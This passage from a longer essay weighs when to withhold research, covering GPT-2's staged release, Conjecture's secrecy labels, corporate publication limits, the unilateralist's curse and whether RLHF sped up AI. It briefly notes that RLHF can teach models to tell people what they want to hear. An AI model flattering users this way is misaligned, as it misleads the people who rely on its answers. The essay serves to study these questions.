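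The field had about six months before Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, who had just finished master's degrees at Brown University, released their own full-size version in August. They followed OpenAI's description to collect similar web pages and used about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They argued that many others could do the same, and that people who wanted to detect machine-written text needed a large model to work with.

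In June, Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced that he had replicated GPT-2 and would release it. After talking to OpenAI and others, he decided not to, although he still doubted that the model was very dangerous. He had come to think that a habit of restraint was worth protecting because later models might be very dangerous.

When OpenAI released the full model in November, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse" so far. Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72 and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI gave the small difference between the two largest versions as a reason for releasing the full model.

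It is unclear what the delay achieved. The lack of observed misuse might mean that GPT-2 was harmless, that the staged release worked, or that nobody could recognize machine-written spam. The first explanation seems most likely, because little changed after the full model came out. The delay also stopped protecting anything once Gokaslan and Cohen had published, more than two months before OpenAI released the full model. Releasing in stages did at least let OpenAI adjust its plan as it learned more, which an all-or-nothing decision in February would not have allowed. But a trial with a fairly harmless model is weak evidence of how the same procedure would work with a dangerous one.

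### Conjecture's labels

Leahy went on to co-found Conjecture, an alignment company in London, which published its internal rules for secrets in 2022. Conjecture was worried about speeding up the arrival of artificial general intelligence, so its policy covers information that could do this, such as code or a theory that lets people train networks faster. The policy also covers the fact that Conjecture has used, or is interested in using, a published speed-up, because other companies would learn from this which of many published ideas deserve their attention.

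The argument for telling few people is that each person told adds to the risk of a leak. If each of 30 employees has a 99 per cent chance of keeping all the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 keep them is 74 per cent (0.99³⁰). At 95 per cent each it is 21 per cent, and at 90 per cent each it is 4 per cent. The calculation assumes that people leak independently, which is only roughly true, but more careful assumptions would be unlikely to make a secret safe if the whole company knows it.

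Every project therefore gets one of three labels.

| Label | Who may know | What it takes to loosen the label |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | People named on a written list | Every member of the project and the company's "infohazard coordinator" agree to make it private |
| Private | Named groups, such as Conjecture's staff or another alignment organisation | Every member agrees to make it public, and a strong majority of trusted outsiders approves |
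| Public | Anyone | Nothing, and Conjecture assumes that nobody can take it back |

The coordinator, who was Leahy, sees every secret and private project. Anyone can ask to start a project as a secret, and the coordinator must show good reason to refuse. Staff shouldn't volunteer that they are keeping a secret, but if someone asks directly, they should say that they are following a policy and explain why it exists.

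One person's request is usually enough to make a new project secret, while publishing a private one requires everyone's agreement and outside approval. This bias toward secrecy is sensible if nobody can undo a leak. But the quarterly review covers the policy and the lists of names, and sets no date for reconsidering whether a particular secret still needs keeping, so secrets will tend to accumulate.

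The policy also gives one person, the coordinator, a great deal of power. The coordinator decides whether a leak was deliberate, and anyone who leaks deliberately loses their job, including senior leaders. If the coordinator is the suspect, the next person in line decides, perhaps with outside help. The policy explicitly excludes information that would merely embarrass the company. An employee who suspected that a secret was merely embarrassing would have had to complain to the head of the company or one of his deputies.

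Sharing secrets between organisations is also difficult because researchers disagree about what is dangerous. One suggestion from the field is that a researcher who hears of a supposed hazard from a colleague should keep it secret even if it seems trivial to him, unless he already knew it or later finds it in his own work. Otherwise, researchers with different views would stop telling each other anything. The exception for later findings is hard to apply honestly, since a researcher who has heard a secret may find it partly because he knows where to look.

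### Whether to publish alignment research at all

Conjecture's policy is based on the assumption that some alignment research is safe to publish. Others think that almost none of it is, and that alignment researchers should share ideas privately with people they trust or keep them to themselves.

On this view, the priority is to learn to align a superintelligence before anyone builds one. A paper that brings alignment forward by one month and capabilities by two therefore makes things worse, even if alignment researchers find it useful. Capabilities researchers far outnumber alignment researchers and have far more money, so they can do more with published work. Even papers with small effects can do harm, because those effects add up. Discussing an idea that is already public can also do harm by bringing it to people who had overlooked it. Defenders of this strict view accept that withholding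 research would slow alignment work too, but they think this is the smaller harm.

They are right that the comparison with capabilities is what matters, but their confidence about the result is harder to justify. Part of that confidence rests on the idea that alignment researchers think more clearly than other people in AI and so need fewer new ideas from outside. This belief is flattering to alignment researchers and very hard to check.

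Critics within the alignment community reply that ideas are plentiful in machine learning. Companies ignore most of the clever suggestions they hear, and they don't know which ones work in large systems. An alignment researcher who thinks of a new training trick has probably thought of something that others tried and dropped. But if companies mostly tinker and seldom ask why their methods work, a researcher who does ask might find what they have missed.

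The strict rule also has no obvious limit. Research on music generators draws money and talent into AI, and so does much of ordinary computer science. It's hard to say which of this research someone following the rule could publish.

The best case against strict secrecy comes from experience of working under it. Someone who thinks an idea is too dangerous to discuss rarely searches the literature thoroughly or tests it, so nobody finds out that the idea is old or doesn't work. Researchers seldom publish their failures, so an apparent gap in the literature may be a problem that several doctoral students have already got stuck on. Claiming to hold a dangerous idea also brings status, and other people can't challenge the claim without seeing the idea. Managers can also cite danger to avoid explaining a decision. Showing everything to a small trusted group does little to solve these problems,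 because the group would soon have too much to read, and the next important contributor may be someone it has never heard of.

A researcher who reached this conclusion would let people call a result hazardous only if it met all of these conditions:

- There is strong evidence that it advances capabilities substantially, by more than a typical paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.
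- It works on real systems at scale.
- Machine-learning researchers don't already know about it.
- It has no particular value for safety.

These conditions would rule out most inflated claims. But meeting the requirement for evidence means building something and running it at scale to prove that it is dangerous, which involves doing the capability research and sharing the secret with more people.

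The last condition is a bigger problem. A training method that made models both much easier to control and much more powerful would never count as hazardous under these rules, because it has obvious value for safety. Methods like this are the main reason for the dispute, and the conditions exclude them by definition.

MIRI had treated its researchers' ideas as possibly relevant to capabilities "until proven harmless", whereas these conditions put the burden of proof on those who want to withhold an idea. The better default depends on how often an alignment researcher's private idea would have given an AI company something it lacked, and neither side has a count of such cases. If MIRI and Conjecture eventually released the ideas they had kept secret, outsiders could check how many of those ideas companies had already found or had never needed.

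### Companies with two reasons to keep quiet

MIRI had no product to protect. The companies that build the most capable models do, and their silence is harder to interpret.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) said that the company generally did not publish its capabilities research, to avoid speeding up progress in AI. *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, a summary on the Alignment Forum, lists this research alongside developing methods for improving chatbots and overseeing AI at scale, and studying those methods and trying to break them. Anthropic may well have been sincere about its reason for not publishing, but it also sells its models, and a company with no interest in safety would have kept its training methods from competitors too.

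Google was also withholding research at about the same time, for competitive reasons. Slashdot's *Google Shared AI Knowledge With the World* quotes a Washington Post report that Jeff Dean, the company's longtime head of AI, told his staff in February 2023 to hold off sharing their work outside the company. His staff had published nearly 500 studies since 2019. Three months before Dean's instruction, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which it built partly on research that Google had published.

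Two years later, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's merged AI laboratory, had tightened its rules further. Certain papers had to wait six months, and researchers needed several approvals to publish, according to *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that some papers could not be published at all, including ones with sensitive information about Google's Gemini models. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* mentions research that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and research that exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's.

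All these accounts summarise one newspaper story, which relied on seven current and former DeepMind scientists. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) reports that these scientists described the aim as protecting the company's competitive edge. Some independent support comes from Nicholas Carlini, who studies attacks on machine-learning systems and left DeepMind a month before the story appeared. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years, until he could no longer do the work he thought most important. He blamed the leadership and kept the details private.

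### Telling a safety motive from a business one

Outsiders can't observe a company's motives, but the best sign of them is probably the kind of result it withholds. A paper showing that Gemini performs worse than a competitor would not help a terrorist and would hardly help anyone build a stronger model, so withholding it serves to protect DeepMind's reputation. The motive for withholding a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's models is less clear, because attackers might use the paper. But DeepMind could address that risk by telling OpenAI privately and publishing after a deadline, as Google's Project Zero does with software vulnerabilities.

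Publishing a good safety method is some evidence of a safety motive, because the company gives up an advantage by letting competitors use the method for free. The evidence isn't strong, because papers also attract researchers and goodwill.

Whether a company uses a method it has withheld is another clue to why it withheld it. If it withholds a training method for fear of speeding up AI but uses the method in its next product, it denies the benefit only to its competitors, and the stronger product may push them to move faster anyway. Using the method while keeping it from others is more reasonable if the company feared misuse.

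Finally, a safety embargo should end when the danger has passed or a defence is in place. The six-month embargo on certain papers looks more like an estimate of how long a competitive lead lasts, though it could also be a rough compromise between people with different aims.

Anthropic is an example of how much an outsider can learn from these signs. Carlini joined the company after talking with its staff, from the founders to junior researchers, for more than twenty hours. He came to believe that Anthropic publishes safety research because safety shouldn't be a competitive advantage, and that it doesn't publish how it trains its best models because "that isn't research". In 2023 the company had said that it withheld this information because it didn't want to speed up AI. Each reason may be true of different people there. Carlini was about to join the company when he formed his view, and he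 admits that he received assurances other researchers might not get.

OpenAI's charter draws a similar line. In it, OpenAI said it expected to publish less in general, but also expected that sharing safety research would become more important. This distinction is easy to apply to a test that catches models lying, which is safety research, or to a technique that halves the cost of training, which is capabilities research. It doesn't settle whether to publish a method that keeps a model following its instructions through a long task, because that method is both. A manager who classifies it as model training can keep it private without mentioning a hazard, and nobody outside the company will know there was a choice about publishing it.

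### Putting the decision on record

Navaie's code of July 2026 would require a record of that choice. Before restricting any alignment material, the committee must complete a form on who could misuse it, what safeguards might help and when to reconsider. Any missing answer is by itself grounds for refusing the restriction. The public log then shows the kinds of material withheld and the date for re-evaluation, without revealing the material itself. Outsiders can object that the restriction is too broad, that the committee wasn't independent, or that the date has passed. Objections go to a new committee, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision.

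The procedure gets stricter as more depends on the research. If a company uses a result to justify releasing a model, the code requires a standing body like the boards that review medical research on people, with minutes and a signed statement from the chair. A company's own safety team can replace the outside expert where the knowledge is proprietary, but a claim that a method reduces catastrophic risk still needs a named outside reviewer.

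This would have helped with several of the problems above. If MIRI had logged its 2017 programme with a review date, someone would have had to ask in 2020 whether a failed approach still needed protecting. A DeepMind manager who wanted to hold back an unflattering comparison would have had trouble naming anyone who could misuse it. Conjecture would have had to set a date or condition for reconsidering each secret, which its own rules did not require.

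The log would alert competitors to withheld research. Conjecture's staff were not supposed to reveal even how many secret projects existed, because news of a secret attracts attention, as Google found when it announced its quantum circuits. An entry reading only "training code, delayed release" would reveal much less than Google did, but competitors would still learn which laboratory had found something worth hiding.

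The code is also voluntary, and companies have less reason to adopt it the more they have to hide. Commercial confidentiality is a legitimate ground for restriction under the code, but the form covers only misuse, so a company protecting a trade secret would have to leave the form incomplete or invent a threat.

The same wording is a poor fit for the kind of result that worried MIRI and Conjecture. If a method would help any well-meaning company train a stronger model, the truthful answer to the misuse question may be that nobody would misuse it, which would leave the committee little ground to restrict it. For the committee to weigh such a result, the form would also have to ask how much sooner the method would bring stronger systems and how much safety research would suffer if the method were withheld.

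## What decides whether withholding works: the precedents compared

Whether withholding a result does any good depends on who goes without it during the delay and what they would have done with it. Shevlane and Dafoe divide that question into factors that researchers can check in any field. The length of the delay is a poor measure of success. A ninety-day software embargo can succeed if users have the fix by the time it ends. Differential cryptanalysis stayed out of print for sixteen years, and for all that time other designers built ciphers it could break.

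### Who gains from a publication

Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether a publication would help attackers more than defenders. They leave out other benefits of open science, such as economic growth and easier oversight of laboratories, so a paper that fails their test could still be worth publishing.

They begin with whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or from another attacker who has.

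Attackers also have to be able to use what they learn. Code that exploits a software flaw may be all they need, but to use a paper on reactors, they also need uranium, pure graphite and a great deal of money. Some defensive knowledge also helps attackers, because anyone who knows how a detector works can try to evade it.

A rival who discovers a withheld result may not use it. *Secrecy, simultaneous discovery, and the theory of nuclear reactors* traces the four-factor formula, an elementary piece of reactor theory. Physicists in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States discovered it independently at least six times while wartime secrecy cut them off from one another. Most of them then ignored it, and they combined it with experiments in only two cases. Rediscovery by a rival is therefore less alarming if the rival doesn't see what the result is for.

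Shevlane and Dafoe ask the same two questions about defenders and add some about the defence itself. A warning is worth little if everybody already knows about the danger, and worth more if it gets additional people working on a solution, provided one exists. Some weaknesses can be removed with a small change, while others are part of how the system works. In their bleakest example, publishing the engineering of uranium enrichment in the 1960s, such as centrifuge blueprints, would have helped India and Pakistan destroy each other's cities but would not have helped anyone build better bunkers.

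The last factor is how easily a defence spreads. A website's owner can fix it for every visitor at once, but master-keyed locks have to be replaced one door at a time.

Shevlane and Dafoe advise researchers to apply all this to a line of research and its likely successors, because a single paper can look harmless when the next one won't be. Some critics thought GPT-2's text was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda, so OpenAI had no reason to hold the model back. Within a year, other teams had built models that could write text to fit a given headline.

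### The trouble with borrowing from software

Researchers who published language models after GPT-2 often justified doing so with arguments from software security. A team at the University of Washington released the code for Grover, a model designed to write fake news, arguing partly that malicious people could easily build their own. Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, had criticised OpenAI's caution because he thought such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he said they were dangerous and that this was a reason for more openness. Aaron Gokaslan, who copied GPT-2, pointed out that software embargoes often last only about a month.

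These arguments work for a typical software flaw, which can be fixed quickly and completely and would probably have been found by somebody else anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers not to assume any of this about their own field, mainly because so much AI misuse exploits social habits that nobody can patch.

They also doubted that detection would solve the problem. Articles by Grover that got past its developers' detector were harder to catch unless the detector was trained on many more of them. Detecting a cloned voice on the telephone might mean monitoring ordinary people's calls. They tentatively concluded that publication would do more harm than good to security in "a significant fraction of cases" in AI.

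The software side of this comparison has also weakened since 2020. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems' ability to find and fix flaws with a decade of public records. Outside maintainers had fixed only 5 to 26 per cent of the flaws that finders sent them in bulk, against 58 to 94 per cent in programmes that selected their reports more carefully or worked inside the owner's process. Some of the low figures predate language models, and the programmes differ in other ways. But an AI researcher who appeals to software norms today is relying on quick fixes that many software projects can't deliver either.

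### Should it matter that someone else will publish?

Shevlane and Dafoe argue that researchers should not excuse publishing a risky paper by saying that someone else will publish it anyway. If six groups have the same result and each publishes because it expects another to, all six will publish, even if they would all have preferred that no one did.

The objection is that a researcher controls only one paper. If a rival is certain to publish next week, withholding the paper protects people for only a week, because attackers can learn just as much from the rival's. The researcher may also lose credit for the discovery. Shevlane and Dafoe count what attackers would discover on their own, so it is odd to leave out what they would read elsewhere. Leaving it out overstates how much a single decision can achieve.

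It seems best to use their rule for setting norms, and to count rivals when estimating what one group's silence would do.

Rivals can also change their minds. Connor Leahy announced that he would release his copy of GPT-2, but dropped the plan after talking to OpenAI and others. A group that treats a rival's publication as inevitable won't try to talk the rival out of it.

### The cases side by side

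The table counts the groups now known to have been able to find each result, so most of the numbers are minimums. The fission count includes Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who noticed the extra neutrons in 1939 and at first decided to tell nobody (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016, *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*).

| Result | Groups able to find it | How long the secret held | How it ended | What defenders lost | Who decided |
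|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons from fission, 1939 | At least four | About two weeks | The Paris team published | Almost nothing | Each laboratory for itself |
| Carbon's absorption of neutrons, 1940 | At least two, one of which got it wrong | Through the war | The war ended | Britain may have dismissed carbon too soon | Columbia, then a scientists' committee |
| Differential cryptanalysis, 1974 | Very few outside government at first | About 16 years | Academics rediscovered it | Designers built ciphers it could break | IBM, after talks with the NSA |
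| Master-key flaw | Many locksmiths | About a century | An outsider published | Customers kept buying weak locks | The lock trade, by custom |
| Ordinary software flaw | Unknown, and rising | Usually up to 90 days | A fix or a deadline | Time to protect themselves | The finder and the vendor |
| Spectre and Meltdown, 2017 | At least four | 216 days | Outsiders noticed the repairs | Smaller firms had little time to prepare | Google and the chip makers |
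| H5N1 methods, 2011 | Two | About six months | The government's advisers changed their advice | Probably little | Journals and authors, under government pressure |
| Full GPT-2 model, 2019 | At least two | Six months | Two graduates released a copy | A large model for testing detectors | OpenAI |
| Elliptic-curve circuits, 2026 | A few specialists, then over a hundred contestants | Nine months unannounced, then two | A French researcher published | An up-to-date cost for the attack | Google |

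Whether withholding works seems to depend more on how many people are looking for a result than on how many could find it. Several quantum computing specialists could probably have found Google's circuits in 2025, but nobody published them until Google had announced what the circuits could do.

Withholding also works better when one body has influence over everyone who has the result. One American agency had funded both H5N1 groups, but in 1939 nobody had such influence over the physicists in both New York and Paris.

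A delay is also useful only if there is something to wait for, such as a software fix or, with H5N1, the authors' clarifications. Delaying Google's circuits would have meant waiting for a change of cryptography that was still years away. But the nine cases differ in too many ways to tell how much each factor contributed.

### Secrets missing from the record

The table includes only secrets that came out. If an intelligence agency found a method in 1985 and has told nobody, that method is missing. Judging secrecy from these cases alone would therefore lead us to underestimate how long secrets last. The secret of how a hydrogen bomb works was almost missing too. According to Bostrom and colleagues, probably only four governments knew it until the late 1970s, when staff at the *Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced it together and published it.

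Lbath and colleagues cite an estimate that largely avoids this problem because it starts from secrets that people were still keeping. It puts the share of privately held software flaws that other people rediscover at about 5.7 per cent a year. At that rate, others would take almost twelve years to find half of them. The estimate predates current AI systems, but it suggests that secrets used to last longer than they appear to in the table.

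Histories of secrecy also leave out needless secrets. If a researcher withholds a harmless idea, nobody else learns that there was anything to lose, so the loss goes unrecorded. Leaving out these cases makes withholding look less harmful than it is, while leaving out well-kept secrets makes it look less effective. I don't know of a way to tell which omission is larger.

Researchers could find out whether withholding works by registering each secret when they start keeping it, as Anthropic does with its ledger of software flaws. Someone could later count how many of the secrets other people rediscovered and how many never needed to be kept.

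### How silence fails as groups multiply

A result is less likely to stay unpublished when more groups have it. Suppose that each of *n* groups has the same result and a probability of 0.1 of publishing it within a year, whatever the others do. The chance that none of them publishes it that year is 0.9ⁿ, which is 53 per cent for 6 groups and 4 per cent for 30.

By the same arithmetic, if one group stays silent, the secret has a 59 per cent chance of surviving the year when there are five other groups, but only a 5 per cent chance when there are 29. One group's restraint can therefore help in a small field, but it achieves almost nothing in a large one unless others join in.

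Each group's eagerness to publish matters about as much as the number of groups. With 30 groups, halving each one's probability of publishing from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the chance that none publishes from 4 to 21 per cent, about the same effect as halving the number of groups. Funders and editors can make groups less eager, for instance by protecting their claim to have been first, though that protection did not persuade the French in 1939.

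Real research groups are not independent, since they read the same papers and often reach the next step at about the same time. News that a result exists can also bring in new groups, as Google's announcement did. In the autumn of 1945, nine academics who had not worked on the American bomb project tried to work out its technical details, dividing the subject among themselves for a series of seminars (Physics Today's *A tale of openness and secrecy*).

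### The unilateralist's curse

The calculation above leaves open whether publishing would be a mistake. Bostrom and colleagues consider a case where it would be, and everyone involved wants only what is best for the world. Each person estimates the value of publishing and publishes if the estimate is positive. The estimates are right on average, but each contains a random error.

Suppose the true value of publishing is −1, and people's errors in estimating it follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Each person will wrongly think publication beneficial about 16 per cent of the time. But it takes only one person to publish, so with *N* people the chance of a mistaken publication is 1 − 0.84ᴺ. That is 29 per cent for two people, 50 per cent for four and 58 per cent for five. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It resembles the "winner's curse" at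 auctions, where the winner often pays too much because the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the most.

A researcher who wants to publish when several equally informed colleagues do not should therefore suspect an error in their own estimate of the value of publishing, since it is the most optimistic. One remedy is to require a larger estimated benefit before acting. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that, if good and bad initiatives are equally common and their values vary about as much as the errors in estimating them, each of two people should act only if their estimate is above 0.54, and each of four only if it is above 1.

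Another remedy is to vote. On the same assumptions, a majority of five people would wrongly approve publication only about 3 per cent of the time. People who can't safely discuss the result can at least imagine how such a vote would go.

This is a good argument for restraint, but it depends on knowing why the others are silent. Their silence is evidence against publishing if they found the result and judged it too dangerous, but not if they never found it. A researcher working alone often can't tell which is true.

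A cautious researcher who accepts the argument also cannot stop anyone else from publishing. If one of the five people resolves never to publish, the chance that one of the other four publishes by mistake is still 50 per cent. The people most likely to publish are also the least likely to accept the argument. Some of them will also want money or credit, which the model leaves out.

Giving everyone a veto creates the opposite problem. If the true value of publication is +1 and any of four people can block it, someone will block it half the time. Conjecture's rule has this weakness because it requires every member of a project to agree before the work becomes public. The rule makes sense only if publishing by mistake is much worse than withholding by mistake.

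Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not favour their advice against acting alone. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US government study of the Vietnam War, when most people with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses this concession to argue against them. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people in the past were often too deferential, so a bias towards acting alone may have corrected another mistake. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so they probably need less encouragement to publish. The reply is weaker for companies with trade secrets, which have the opposite incentive.

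### What a delay has to achieve

Withholding a result can do more harm than it prevents, even if the result stays secret. In a second example, again with invented numbers, a group could withhold a result for a year. With the result, attackers would do 100 units of harm in that time. Without it, defenders would lose 40 units of protection, and errors that outside readers would have caught would do another 20 units of harm. The delay breaks even if it prevents 60 of the attackers' 100 units of harm.

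If no attacker finds the result independently, the delay prevents all 100 units of harm, for a net gain of 40. If there is a 40 per cent chance that attackers already have it, the expected harm prevented falls to 60 and the net gain is zero. Above 40 per cent, the group should publish.

If another group openly publishes the result halfway through the year, attackers, defenders and critics all get it. The harm prevented falls to 50 units and the losses fall to 30, so the delay still has a net benefit of 20 units.

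This partly supports Shevlane and Dafoe's rule. The prospect that someone else will publish makes the decision matter less, but that alone doesn't change which choice is better. Private rediscovery by attackers can change it, because they gain while defenders still have nothing. The support is only partial because some drawbacks of withholding, such as lost credit, don't shrink when a rival publishes, and the rival's version may be more dangerous or less useful to defenders.

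By this measure, withholding Google's circuits in 2026 was not worth it, because no computer could run them at the time. It is much less clear whether withholding differential cryptanalysis was worth it, because other governments could have used it immediately.

### When AI systems do the research

AI systems can shorten the time to independent rediscovery by letting more people search and making each search faster. Most of the evidence so far comes from software. Lbath and colleagues report that 10,326 different finders were credited in public vulnerability records between January and October 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. People who had never been credited before received 70 per cent of the credits. Few records include the tool used, so it isn't clear how much of the increase is due to AI.

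People who use the same model to examine the same program may also find the same flaws. In April and May 2026, maintainers discussed this on a security mailing list, where one contributor argued that any flaw found by a language model should count as already public. Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the software company Red Hat, reported that independent groups using these models were finding the same flaws during embargoes. Greg KH (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, reported duplicate findings in the Linux kernel within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In the same discussion, Bagnall (2026) estimated that maybe a third of the valid security bugs in Samba, a file-sharing program, are reported more than once.

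The older estimate of 5.7 per cent a year implies that only about 1.4 per cent of flaws would be rediscovered in 90 days. The comparison is rough, because that estimate covered flaws people were keeping secret, while the maintainers were describing reports they received. But the gap is so wide that rediscovery has probably become much more common, at least in popular software.

A test from May 2026 suggests the opposite. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave other models the files containing six flaws linked to Anthropic's Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Even when given the right files, these models missed most of what a stronger system had found. The sample is small, though, and a bigger search budget might have turned up more.

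Weaker models also catch up. The developers of GLM 5.3 released it for anyone to download in August, four months after selected partners got Mythos Preview. In Anthropic's comparison, GLM 5.3 produced working browser attacks in 12 per cent of 410 attempts, against 14 per cent for Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues put the usual delay at about eight months across twelve security benchmarks. Withholding a result may therefore keep it secret for some months if it was found with a restricted model, but may gain no time if it was found with a public one.

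How much AI speeds up rediscovery probably depends on how easily a computer can check the answer. The contest to improve on Google's circuits scored entries automatically, so AI agents could try thousands of changes without asking an expert. Long and colleagues report that contestants started with a circuit that scored more than three times as high as Google's, where lower is better, and had cut that score by 86 per cent by late July. They could read published designs by then, so this shows how fast people can improve a known idea, which is easier than finding a hidden one. AI would help much less with a result like Fouchier's, which somebody has to test in ferrets.

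Faster rediscovery has not yet led to visibly faster attacks. Lbath and colleagues found that, among flaws a US government agency listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, the median time to listing has stayed between two and five days every year since 2022. Defenders may be keeping up, or attackers may not yet be using AI widely, but the records don't show which. Fixes have not become faster either. In one large disclosure programme, vendors have taken a median of 96 to 119 days to fix a flaw every year since 2016.

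An embargo long enough to develop a typical fix therefore gives more people time to find the flaw than it did a few years ago. Bagnall still sees a reason for vendors to release fixes together, because AI also makes it easier to work out an attack from a patch.

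## Applying the comparison to published alignment results

Most alignment research is public, so asking whether researchers should have withheld it means imagining what would have happened if they had. A few years of hindsight make this easier. Training on human feedback helped companies make products that people wanted, which may have sped up AI development. A discovery about how language models work internally helped engineers test new designs. A discovery about how misbehaviour spreads has mostly helped people who want to prevent it.

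### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

A language model first learns to predict text, and a good predictor doesn't necessarily do what people ask. It may follow a question with more questions, as if continuing a quiz. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is used to correct this. People write some good answers for the model to imitate. They then compare several of the model's answers, and a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores from the second model.

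*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that raters preferred the answers of InstructGPT, a 1.3-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3 retrained with human feedback, to those of the original 175-billion-parameter model. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT 85 ± 3 per cent of the time, or 71 ± 4 per cent when the original was first given some examples of how to respond.

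The raters preferred the small model's replies because the original, larger model was bad at following instructions, not because the small one knew more. They were judging replies to the kind of request that OpenAI's customers sent. Customers pay for useful replies, so the method was very valuable commercially. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had also trained with human feedback, and two months later analysts estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users.

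Paul Christiano worked on RLHF at OpenAI until the start of 2021. Defending that work, Christiano (2023) argued that researchers had to build the simple method before they could make progress on better ones. He never expected RLHF to be enough for very capable systems, because people can't reliably judge actions they don't understand. But the methods he had more hope for, such as having AI systems help people judge difficult answers, need much of the same machinery.

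He didn't think RLHF had sped up AI much. Companies could get most of the commercial benefit by training models to imitate good answers, and somebody would have developed RLHF anyway once it was worth the money. He guessed that everything he did at OpenAI had brought powerful AI closer by a matter of days.

A critic commenting on the post thought ChatGPT alone had done as much for AI development as $10 billion of extra investment, largely by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic gave RLHF at least half the credit. Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded mainly because it was easy to use and because the public hadn't noticed how good language models had become. He thought ChatGPT would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it only on good dialogues.

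When Christiano and the critic compared estimates, they disagreed less than it had seemed. Christiano thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have slowed AI by one to four weeks, and the critic thought eight to sixteen. If half of that effect was due to RLHF, the critic's estimate for RLHF alone is four to eight weeks. Christiano's would be a small part of his one to four weeks.

Neither Christiano nor the critic had good evidence about how much RLHF had contributed. OpenAI had sold one model trained to imitate highly rated answers and another trained with RLHF, and Christiano had seen only modest differences between them. Other commenters pointed out that the two models might have differed in more than the training method. The critic's best example was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved badly in February 2023. The critic called it economically unviable and blamed the lack of RLHF.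 But this relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot, and others thought Microsoft had just trained it poorly.

One commenter suggested that RLHF may be only slightly better at producing good answers but much better at preventing bad ones, which worry large companies before a product release. If so, RLHF sped up AI by making models safer to sell, and OpenAI could not have published the safety benefit without also speeding up AI.

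Christiano found a different criticism more persuasive. Most of the ambitious methods that were supposed to follow RLHF didn't work on models as weak as GPT-3. He had expected them to work on fairly small models and underestimated the size needed by a factor of about a hundred, so researchers could have waited and worked on something else. This seems a better objection than the one about ChatGPT because it undermines his main reason for developing RLHF early.

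To keep RLHF secret, OpenAI would have had to start in 2017, when Christiano and his colleagues published their first paper on it. Even then the basic idea was not new, because academics had already trained simpler systems on people's judgements. By 2022, withholding the InstructGPT paper would have protected only the details. It would not have prevented the race, because rivals and investors were reacting to ChatGPT. To prevent it, OpenAI would have had to leave RLHF out of ChatGPT or not release ChatGPT at all. Selling ChatGPT but keeping the paper secret would still have caused most of the acceleration, and it would have made it harder for other developers to get their models to behave well.

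Secrecy would also have made it harder for outsiders to study the method's faults. Outsiders have since found many, including that the method can teach models to tell people what they want to hear.

Reinforcement learning has become more important since InstructGPT. Developers now also reward models for solving problems whose answers a computer can check. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that reinforcement learning teaches models to solve science problems and write code, as well as to be helpful, honest and harmless. The table gives some of his figures for OpenAI's models, as reported in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. AECI is Anthropic's index of general capability.

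| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 were almost equally good at predicting text, but o3 scored 22 points higher on capability. Most of that gain probably came from rewards for correct answers rather than from human preferences, so RLHF was responsible for only part of it.

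### Induction heads and the design of H3

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model. In 2022 Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, which form inside transformers, the type of network behind nearly all large language models. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) explains that they work as pairs of components, in different layers, that copy or complete patterns. If a text mentions Marta Okafor and later repeats "Marta", the heads make "Okafor" a likely next word. When induction heads form during training, the model suddenly gets much better at learning from examples in its prompt.

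By December 2022, researchers designing a possible alternative to the transformer were using this idea. A transformer looks back over all the earlier text for each new word, which takes a lot of computation when the text is long. A state-space model keeps a running summary instead, which takes less computation, but these models were worse at language.

*Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022) used two toy tests to look for the reason. In the induction-head test, the model has to recall what followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. In the associative recall test, it has to remember several pairs, such as letters and numbers, and give the right number when a letter reappears. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for two-layer models.

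| Model | Induction-head test | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D, an earlier state-space model | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces, another | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3, the new design | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention, as in a transformer | 100.0 | 100.0 |

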